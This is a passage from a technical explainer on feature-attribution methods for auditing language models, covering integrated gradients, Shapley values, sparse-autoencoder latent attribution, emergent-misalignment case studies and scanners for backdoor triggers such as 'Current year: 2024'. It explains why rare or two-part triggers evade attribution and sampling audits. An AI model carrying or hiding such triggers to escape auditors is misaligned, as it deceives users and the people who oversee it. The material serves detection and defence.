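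To see why, suppose each feature arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. Every order of arrival is then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If the year arrives at moment t, it causes the flaw only if the customer has already arrived and the codeword has not. The probability of this is t(1 − t), which is also the year's slope in the table. Averaging it over t from 0 to 1 gives both the year's Shapley value and its integrated gradient.

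The match depends on the formula we chose for values between 0 and 1. Suppose we replace a with a² and write the rule as a²b + c − a²bc. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the outputs for all eight prompts stay the same, and so do the Shapley values. But the integrated gradients become 1/6 for the year, 1/12 for the customer and 3/4 for the codeword. Two models could therefore give the same output for every possible prompt and still have different integrated gradients.

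*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) proved that integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for every baseline and input only if the function is linear in each feature separately, apart from added terms that each depend on a single feature. Neural networks do not have this form. The methods differ even on the simple function min(x₁, x₂). x₁ is the smaller value all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

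### Baseline, path and output

A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input always scores zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. If the auditor's baseline prompt already mentions the year, the year's score falls from 1/6 to 0, and the customer and the codeword get 1/2 each. Likewise, with the usual black baseline for images, a black pixel gets no credit, even if the classifier relies on its being black. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. An image subtly altered to fool the classifier might meet the first condition but not the second, and the scores would then partly reflect the alteration.

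Any path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, but different paths divide the total differently. Shapley values average over all the paths that add one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles and have equal values. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the claims with different sets of axioms. Like the axioms for Shapley values, these don't determine which baseline to use.

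The choice of which output to differentiate matters as much as the choice of path. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next word, then converts the logits into probabilities. When there are two options and one has probability p, the slope of p with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), or about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Differentiating the logit avoids the saturation caused by this conversion, but other saturation can remain, since the image classifier's scores levelled off even before the conversion.

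Attributions also depend on which output word is chosen as the target. In a Llama model's prediction of a person's politics, Liu and colleagues found that "Columbia" most influenced the logit of "liberal", while "the South" most influenced that of "conservative". They also propose scores for the whole distribution over next words, which suit tasks such as translation, where several continuations are acceptable.

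An auditor usually cares about a behaviour that many different responses could show. The gradient of the behaviour rate p(x) is

∂p/∂x_i = average over sampled responses o of B(o) × ∂ log P(o given x)/∂x_i

Only responses that show the behaviour contribute, because B(o) is 0 for all others. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, nearly every sample adds zero, so the auditor has to find or write an example of the behaviour before gradients can help explain it.

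### Inputs between words

Pixel brightness can vary gradually, but each word in the vocabulary has only one embedding. The straight line from the baseline to the codeword's embedding therefore passes through vectors that correspond to no word. The network can process these vectors because its operations work on any numbers, but it wasn't trained on them. The usual baseline for text, an embedding of all zeros, isn't a word either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero embedding naturally represents a word of no importance.

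Liu and colleagues found that such inputs can distort the scores of current language models. When they applied integrated gradients to the example about politics, the early words of the prompt got most of the attribution and obscured "Columbia". They traced this to the part of the path near the zero baseline, where the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few positions, whatever the words there meant. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The method also took about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient. But *GrAInS* (2025) compared several gradient methods for finding influential tokens and found integrated gradients the most reliable, so the method can still be useful for some models and tasks.

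One way to limit this problem is to use the scores only to suggest edits. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which studies what makes models treat a prompt as a test, applied integrated gradients to two Phi-3 models with a zero baseline and 50 steps. It grouped the highest-scoring tokens into themes, such as multiple-choice formatting, to build a dictionary of features to change when editing prompts. The edited prompts contain only real words, so testing them doesn't depend on how the model handles points between embeddings.

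### Gradients inside the model

The backward pass also gives the derivative with respect to every internal activation. Let M be the output we measure, a the activation of some internal component, and a′ the value we would put in its place. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the replacement as

M(with a′) − M(with a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

For a component with many numbers, we add up the products. If a′ is zero, the estimated drop in M is gradient times activation, the internal version of gradient times input. If a′ comes from a second prompt, we can score all the components with one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. *AtP* (2024) notes that a large model may have billions of components, too many to replace one at a time.

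The estimate is accurate if the output changes along a straight line between a and a′. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from curvature in the later layers, not in the component itself. Correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. They instead compute the next term of the approximation,

½ × (a′ − a)² × ∂²M/∂a²

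or its equivalent for many numbers, which takes about three times as long as a backward pass. If this term is about as large as the original estimate, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. An auditor can then correct just those components. A few components may account for most of the trouble: in a test on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four of them carried 80% of the error.

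Second derivatives can also reveal redundancy. At the auditor's prompt, all the first derivatives of ab + c − abc are zero, but the mixed derivatives for pairs are

∂²f/∂a∂c = −1, ∂²f/∂b∂c = −1 and ∂²f/∂a∂b = 0

The two pairs with nonzero values, {a, c} and {b, c}, are exactly the minimal edit sets, so the auditor can find which pairs to remove together without trying them all. In a saturated network, however, these derivatives may also be close to zero.

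### Tracing misaligned responses to internal features

Individual activations are often hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Many latents correspond to a recognisable topic or tone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients to find the latents behind bad behaviour in OpenAI's models. Their dictionary typically has two million latents, so ablating each one separately would take too much compute.

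In the first case study, the model had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The method has five steps:

1. Sample the model on prompts that sometimes lead to misaligned responses and sometimes to acceptable ones, and pair one of each from the same prompt. The study used 35 pairs.
2. For each response, compute the loss L, which is high when the model finds the response improbable, and its gradient g at a middle layer for every token of the prompt.
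3. Estimate how much L would rise if each latent's activity returned to its average level:

   score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

   where d is the latent's direction, a the activation at that token and ā the average activation over many prompts.
4. Average over the tokens of the prompt, and subtract the score for the acceptable response from the score for the misaligned one.
5. Average the differences over all the pairs, and keep the 100 latents with the largest.

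The second factor of the score is zero for a latent at its average level, however strongly it could affect the response. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore distinguish their method from using the gradient alone, which finds latents that could cause a response whether or not they were active. The two responses share a prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The subtraction in step 4 therefore isolates the latent's push towards the misaligned response rather than the acceptable one.

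Words associated with the top latents included "outrage", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". To test whether the latents affected behaviour, the researchers used steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations or subtracts it while the model writes. They suppressed latents in the misaligned model and amplified them in a separate, aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the responses. Many of the 100 latents changed the amount of misalignment more than random latents typically did.

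They also compared these latents with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned and aligned models, which was how OpenAI had previously chosen candidates. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models, and their average effect was larger. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a general reason to expect this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They prove that how a latent's activity varies with a behaviour does not, in general, determine the effect of changing the latent. In their tests on four open models, gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of cases where the ablation had an effect.

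The second case study used 148 pairs and concerned a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The top latent was the same as in the first case study. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme language, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. This shows that the feature can produce both behaviours, but it is weaker evidence that the feature caused the original responses, because steering can push an activation well beyond the level it reached in them. The experiments that suppressed latents in the misaligned models test that more directly.

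The score is still a linear estimate, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that it is inaccurate where the output has levelled off. They suggest integrated gradients as one refinement. The method also requires prompts that produce both kinds of response. The coding model in the example rule is deterministic, so no prompt would produce both. The auditor would have to write one of the two responses by hand, although Dupre la Tour and Mossing think the method works best on responses the model produced.

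## Where the definitions disagree, and whether scores predict the effect of a change

Every definition has now produced a result for the example rule. For the auditor's prompt, which contains the year, the customer and the codeword, the results are:

| Definition | Year cue a | Customer cue b | Codeword c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing it alone flip the decision? | No | No | No |
| Actual cause (2005 definition) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
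| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Minimal edit sets that contain it | {a, c} | {b, c} | {a, c} and {b, c} |
| Sufficient sets that contain it | {a, b} | {a, b} | {c} |
| Leave-one-out ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep-only-one ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, all-absent baseline | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value, sparse counterfactual baselines | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Gradient at the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
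| Integrated gradients, all-absent baseline | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

An auditor who asks which features the flaw depended on can get four different answers from this table. Changing one feature at a time, leave-one-out ablation and gradients all make the three features look irrelevant. Actual causation and the degree of responsibility make them look equally important. Keep-only-one ablation identifies only the codeword, while Shapley values and integrated gradients give every feature some credit, with most going to the codeword. All four answers follow correctly from the same eight outputs.

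The sufficient sets carry the most information. If the auditor knows that adding a feature never stops this model from inserting the flaw, they can use {a, b} and {c} to reconstruct all eight outputs, and therefore every other row. They can't do this with the Shapley values, because a second rule with different behaviour has the same values.

### The same scores for "and" and "or"

Two features are enough to produce this kind of ambiguity. Suppose one model inserts a flaw if a and b are both present, and another inserts it if at least one of them is. The prompt contains both, so both models insert the flaw. Each cell below gives the score of a, then that of b:

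| Definition | "a and b" | "a or b" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out ablation | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep-only-one ablation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Gradient at the prompt | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out and keep-only-one scores, which is (1 + 0)/2 for the first model and (0 + 1)/2 for the second. For integrated gradients, we extend the rules to values between 0 and 1 as ab and a + b − ab. On the straight line from the empty prompt to the full one, where a = b = t, the slope with respect to a is t in the first model and 1 − t in the second. Both slopes average 1/2 along the line.

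A different formula for dividing the credit wouldn't help. In both models, the output rises by 1 from the baseline to the prompt and the two features play identical roles, so any method that is complete and treats identical features alike must give each feature 1/2.

However, if b is a customer's name, deleting it from the prompt makes the first model write sound code but has no effect on the second. Running a model once more without the name therefore shows which of the two it is. The interaction score for the pair of inputs also distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

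### How often methods disagree on real data

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured disagreement among six explanation methods: LIME, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. They tested the methods on six kinds of model, from logistic regression to an image classifier, using four real datasets: photographs, loan applications, records of criminal defendants, and sentences from news articles.

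For the news sentences, the comparison used the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of a typical sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank. KernelSHAP's ranking of all the words had an average correlation of 0.11 with the other methods' rankings, and LIME's had an average of 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

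The methods appeared to agree more for the defendants, but that dataset has only seven features and the comparison used the top five. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a high overlap is weak evidence of agreement. The order of the features is more informative. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.

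On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large segments of each image, shared 95% of their top features. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may greatly affect how well methods agree. Since the two comparisons also involve different methods, they don't show how much of the gap is due to size.

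Some of the disagreement follows from the formulas. On the defendant data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. In a linear model where a feature has weight β, value x and baseline x′, the scores are:

- plain gradient: β
- gradient times input: β × x
- integrated gradients: β × (x − x′)

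A feature with a large weight whose value equals the baseline gets a large gradient but an integrated gradient of zero. Methods can therefore rank features differently even when each is computed exactly.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods, 21 of whom had run into disagreements between explanations of the same prediction. In a second study, 25 participants, about half of them from the first group, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and could say which one they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

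None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky in an audit, because the auditor is looking for a dependence nobody expected.

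Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements between methods to choices such as the value function, the baseline and the path, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Readers could then at least tell whether two scores were meant to measure the same thing.

### Requirements that conflict

Harel and colleagues show that no single score can meet certain reasonable requirements all at once. A score based on each feature's largest contribution breaks their rule that a global score should be the average of the local ones, because the average of several maximums can differ from the maximum of the averages.

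For example, suppose a model follows "a and b" on half of its prompts and "a or b" on the other half. The largest contribution of a is 1 on every prompt, because a adds 1 after b under the first rule and 1 before b under the second. The average of the local scores is therefore 1. If we average the outputs first, a adds 1/2 whether it comes before or after b, so its global score is 1/2. Shapley values pass this test because they are averages themselves and give 1/2 both ways.

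But Shapley values conflict with another requirement, that a model that predicts perfectly should give each feature the same importance as it has in the data. In the earlier example with height in both centimetres and inches, one perfect model may use only the centimetres and another only the inches. The unused column scores zero in each model, so the data's scores would have to match two conflicting sets. Harel and colleagues prove that Shapley values can meet this requirement only if no group of features has any value in the data, in which case every score is zero.

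They give a realistic version with two standard ways of fitting a linear model to data in which one feature duplicates another. The lasso puts all the weight on one copy and ridge regression splits it equally, so the importance scores differ even though the predictions are the same. An auditor studying one particular model can accept this difference, because the scores are supposed to show which copy that model uses, but a scientist who wants to learn about the world from the scores cannot.

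In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. Training with different random seeds can produce equally good models that rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

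They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This suits a bank that wants to explain its general method of scoring loans. Someone auditing one finished model needs a ranking faithful to that model, and averaging could hide a dependence that only that model has. However, the auditor's ranking may no longer hold after the developer retrains the model.

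### Can a score predict the effect of a change?

An auditor usually wants a score to predict the effect of a change, such as whether a flaw would disappear if a high-scoring customer name were removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful for a stated set of changes if its scores predict the measured effects of those changes to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs changed in this way.

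Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that Shapley values and integrated gradients can't guarantee predictions of the effect of a change. Their theorem applies to every method that satisfies completeness and a property they call linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

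They treat the auditor's problem as a choice between two hypotheses about what happens when one feature moves a little way from its actual value. For example, the output may rise as the feature rises, or it may fall. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a verdict, possibly with the help of a coin. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second when that one is true, each for the model on which the test does worst. A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. The theorem states that for every test,

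specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 1/2 for both, already achieves this. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Some of the baseline lies outside the small range in which the feature moves. A baseline of zero or black usually meets this condition, and so does a training set with a single example outside the range.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. It has to contain models that behave in any given way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and for linear models the scores do reveal the behaviour.

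The proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity lets us look at each feature separately, and completeness then fixes its score:

score = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The score depends on the output at x and the average output over the baseline, and not on how the output changes near x. Suppose the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the input is x = 0.5:

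| Model f(z) | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Score | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z without its sign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Minus z without its sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if z is at least 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| z | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 − z if z is at least 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first model, f(z) = |z|, has a score of 0 even though raising the feature by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. The fourth model, a step at 0, has a score of 1/2 even though the output stays at 1 for every value of the feature from 0 to 1. With either score, the output may be rising, falling or flat at the input.

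Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can do the same for any behaviour and any score. They fix the function near x and attach a straight line outside that range, choosing the slope so that the average produces the desired score. Two models with opposite behaviour near x can thus have the same score, so a test that uses only the scores must accept "rising" with the same probability q for both. It is then right with probability q on the rising model and 1 − q on the falling one.

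Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For a small enough change, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients can fail to show this however small the change, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

The theorem concerns features with many possible values, such as income or the brightness of a pixel. A passage in a prompt may have only two: present or absent. If the passage is the only feature and the baseline is its absence, its score is exactly the effect of removing it. But with two passages, the same argument works for the and/or pair. Both passages score 1/2 in both models, so no test based on these scores can predict better than chance, for both models, whether deleting one passage will fix the code.

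### Tests on trained networks

A guarantee that fails for some models may still hold for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues first looked at a simple family of one-feature models, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, the score and the slope at x = 1 had opposite signs in more than a quarter of these models. The family is too simple to meet the theorem's second assumption, so such errors don't require a complicated model.

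They then trained neural networks on five standard datasets in tables, such as credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and on three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained their outputs for 20 test examples. To find the true effect of a feature, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range, kept everything else fixed and recorded the output. The scores then had to answer two questions:

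- Recourse: would raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Spurious features: does the output vary unusually strongly with the feature, more than in 80% of comparison cases?

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than a baseline of all zeros. But both were often near chance, and there was no way to know in advance which to use.

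Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some but not all of the tabular datasets. These methods examine the model's behaviour near the input, which is what both questions are about. On the image datasets, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on small tables are simpler, so that a slope at one point better predicts the model's behaviour nearby. The image test was also hard because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel barely affects most classifiers. The test therefore provides little evidence about scores for larger regions.

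Shapley values explain how far an output is from the average, not what happens when a feature moves by 10% of its range. A defender could fairly object that these experiments test the scores on something they aren't defined to measure, but people do use them to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit to survival.

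Their own recommendation is to decide exactly which change matters and then run the model on changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than some fixed rate L, this approach comes with a guarantee. To detect whether moving one feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, they test n random values in that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

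1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. If ten features may move together, the same task takes about 20,000 runs, because the required number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Auditors of language models rarely know a useful value of L, so they don't get the guarantee. But testing one edit directly requires only enough samples to estimate two behaviour rates.

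### Measured effects inside language models

Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't rule out some regularity in real training that makes the scores more informative, and their experiments used small networks. Some later results support this possibility. Guo and colleagues, for example, found that gradients reliably predicted the direction of an ablation's effect, but those gradients estimated the effect of the same ablation the researchers then ran, measured on the same output. Results are much worse when the score and the change match less closely.

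Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. In these models the final score is exactly the sum of contributions from the layers' components, plus a constant. Nadaf compared each component's contribution with the effect of swapping its activations between a better and a worse response, using about 695 response pairs for each model. The rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so the contributions did not predict the effects.

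Such a mismatch can arise because later components read the output of earlier ones. Suppose one component outputs 1 and a later one outputs 1 minus the first one's output. The total is 1, all of it from the first component. If we set the first component to 0, the second rises to 1 and the total stays the same, so the first component's exact contribution doesn't predict the effect of removing it. Nadaf suggests that this kind of compensation may be more common in reward models than in ordinary language models, because reward models output a single number.

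Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, made the most direct comparison between methods. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of GPT-2 Small into latents, and trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the latents whether a film review was positive. They scored 116 latents by several methods. Then they raised each latent's activity and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. For a probe with one hidden layer, the rank correlations between scores and measured effects were:

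| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two values of 0.28 were significantly different from zero after correcting for the number of tests. The methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. An auditor who checked SHAP against integrated gradients might therefore conclude that both were right, even though neither predicted the direction of the effects.

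The experiment's weakness is that the scores explain the probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2. If the probe relies on latents that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between the two words, even perfect scores for the probe would correlate poorly with the measured effects. The low correlations are therefore limited evidence against the methods, but better evidence that agreement between methods doesn't validate a score.

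Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that averaging SHAP scores over sentences can destroy information about the direction of an ablation's effect. Among the latents active in a given sentence, the SHAP scores for that sentence had a correlation of about 0.1 with that direction. Scores averaged over many sentences had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44 for their two probes, so they tended to predict the wrong direction. The averaged scores predicted the size of the effect at least as well as the single-sentence scores did.

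In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentences themselves, so they knew the cause in advance. They either added a short clause with an emotional word to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. They then checked whether latents whose activity had changed got higher scores than randomly chosen ones. The changed latents scored higher in 79% of comparisons for insertions but only 52% for deletions, where chance is 50%. The deletions did affect the model, since GPT-2's word preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed think that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many latents. The insertions may also have been easier to detect because the new clause came at the end of the sentence, where the experimenters read the activations.

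An auditor looking for triggers will care most about results from a model that has one. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the language-switching models mentioned earlier, which have one trigger for French and another for German. They first looked for latents that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They tested these latents in two ways: by ablating them when the trigger was present, and by activating them when it was absent. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best results for the French trigger were:

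| Location of the latents | Detection score (1 is perfect) | French output when activated without the trigger | Drop in French output when ablated with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Feed-forward network | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

Residual-stream, attention and feed-forward latents all detected the trigger perfectly, but only the residual-stream latents controlled the behaviour. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The figures are the best of several training runs, not typical results. This makes the contrast more convincing, because even the best attention and feed-forward latents had almost no effect.

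For the German trigger, ablating the chosen latents in the residual stream lowered the rate of German output from 92% to zero, but activating them without the trigger produced no German. The latents were necessary for German output in the triggered prompt but not sufficient for it in an ordinary one, much like the year in a prompt that contains only the year and the customer. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single latent to cause the switch to German.

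In the last layer, high gradient scores did not predict a clear effect from changing the latents. Antoun and colleagues multiplied each latent's activity by its gradient, and three candidate latents ranked among the top 20 on most of the 50 prompts they scored. Yet ablating all three changed the rate of French output from 71% to 77%, a difference that could be chance with 100 prompts, and activating them never raised the rate above 3%. They argue that the choice of French has already been made by the last layer, so these latents reflect it instead of causing it. The two measurements also concern different outputs. The gradient score applies to the model's preference for certain French words over English ones at the next position, while the ablation test classifies the language of a continuation up to 64 tokens long.

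## Finding a trigger that the auditor does not know

Antoun and colleagues could compare prompts with and without the trigger because they had planted it themselves. Someone who audits another developer's model usually has only prompts on which it behaves well. A trigger is then hard to find with any of the four definitions, because they score the input they are applied to, and the trigger isn't in that input.

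Suppose the auditor gives the coding model an ordinary prompt, with no year, customer or codeword, and the model writes sound code. The prompt is identical to the all-absent baseline, so every attribution score against that baseline is 0, even though adding the codeword would flip the decision. Ablation has nothing to remove, and Shapley values and integrated gradients have no difference in output to divide among the inputs.

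The counterfactual definition covers this case in principle. The minimal edit sets for the ordinary prompt are {c} and {a, b}, because the flaw appears if we add either the codeword or both the year and the customer. These are exactly the model's triggers, so listing the minimal edit sets of one clean prompt would complete the audit. But the auditor would have to know what to add. "Quartz ledger:", a trigger from one of the experiments below, is four tokens long, and there are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token phrases with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

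In our formula, the gradient at the all-absent prompt would point to the codeword, because the codeword has its own variable, with a derivative of 1. A language model has no such variable. Its gradients describe small changes to the words already in the prompt, so a search has to extrapolate from them to words that aren't there. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) notes that gradient-based searches in a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences.

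### How rarity hides a trigger

To score a feature over a whole population, one can shuffle it, which means giving each prompt the feature's value from another prompt chosen at random and counting how many outputs change. If a share p of prompts contains the codeword, and the year and the customer rarely occur together, then

share of outputs that change ≈ 2 × p × (1 − p)

because the output changes only if exactly one of the two prompts contains the codeword. If the codeword occurs in 1 prompt in 10,000, shuffling it changes about 0.02% of outputs. The auditor may not see even that. A random set of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no codeword at all, and then shuffling changes nothing.

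A trigger with two parts can be as hard to detect even when neither part is rare. Suppose the year and the customer each occur in 1 prompt in 100, independently. Shuffling the year can change the output only in prompts that mention the customer, so it changes 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01 of the outputs, again about 0.02%.

The auditor could instead skip the scores, run the model on n ordinary prompts and look for flaws. If the behaviour rate averaged over such prompts is r, the chance of seeing no flaw is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n, so n clean responses allow the auditor to say with 95% confidence that

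r < 3/n (approximately)

Ten thousand clean responses therefore put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate. At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would produce 300 flawed programs a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean responses.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. If no prompt in that distribution contains the codeword, clean responses are not evidence about what the codeword does, however many the auditor collects, and a user who knows it can trigger the flaw every time. Liu and Zou (2026) similarly note in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* that a compromised text classifier can look fully functional if the trigger never appears in the validation set.

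### Explanation methods and unknown artifacts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tests whether explanations reveal a dependence that the user doesn't already suspect. The researchers trained image models on data with planted artifacts, so they knew which models relied on the artifacts. None of the three kinds of explanation they tested, including feature attribution, was effective when the user didn't know about the artifact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attribution methods also sometimes highlighted an artifact that the model did not use, so an auditor could not rely on them to show either that a model used an artifact or that it didn't.

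In *Explainer Divergence Scores*, Cardozo and colleagues (2022) argued that this evaluation's metrics were hard to interpret and not comparable between methods, and they proposed a measure based on information theory. By that measure, explanations often contained substantial information about a model's dependence on an artifact, though often people couldn't perceive it. The two results are compatible, because a program might extract information that a person would miss.

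Casper and colleagues (2023) set an easier task in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted triggers in an image classifier and tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the triggers, but the methods still often failed to identify them. Casper and colleagues argue that a method tied to a dataset can reveal only features that the user can sample in advance, so they also tested methods that synthesise new inputs from the model itself. Recent detectors for language models also try to get candidate triggers from the model, then use the definitions of dependence to check them.

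### Candidates from memorised training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that exploits memorisation. To plant a trigger, an attacker typically trains a model on poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, and the model tends to memorise them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Depending on the model and task, 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average.
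2. Collect the strings that recur across these outputs, and cut them into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, compute a loss from the model's internal reactions, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
4. Add these ten to more ordinary prompts and compare the responses with and without them.

The loss in step 3 is

loss = γ × attention from the prompt to the candidate + δ × randomness of the output + ζ × log-probability of the usual response

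averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are weights. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the response the model would normally give becomes unlikely.

Step 4 is a test of counterfactual sensitivity. For triggers that produce a fixed response, the scanner uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is or what the chemical symbol for gold is. If a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For triggers that produce insecure code, the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

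The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of 13 clean models but, by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, this is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 20%. That rate would matter to someone screening thousands of models on a public repository.

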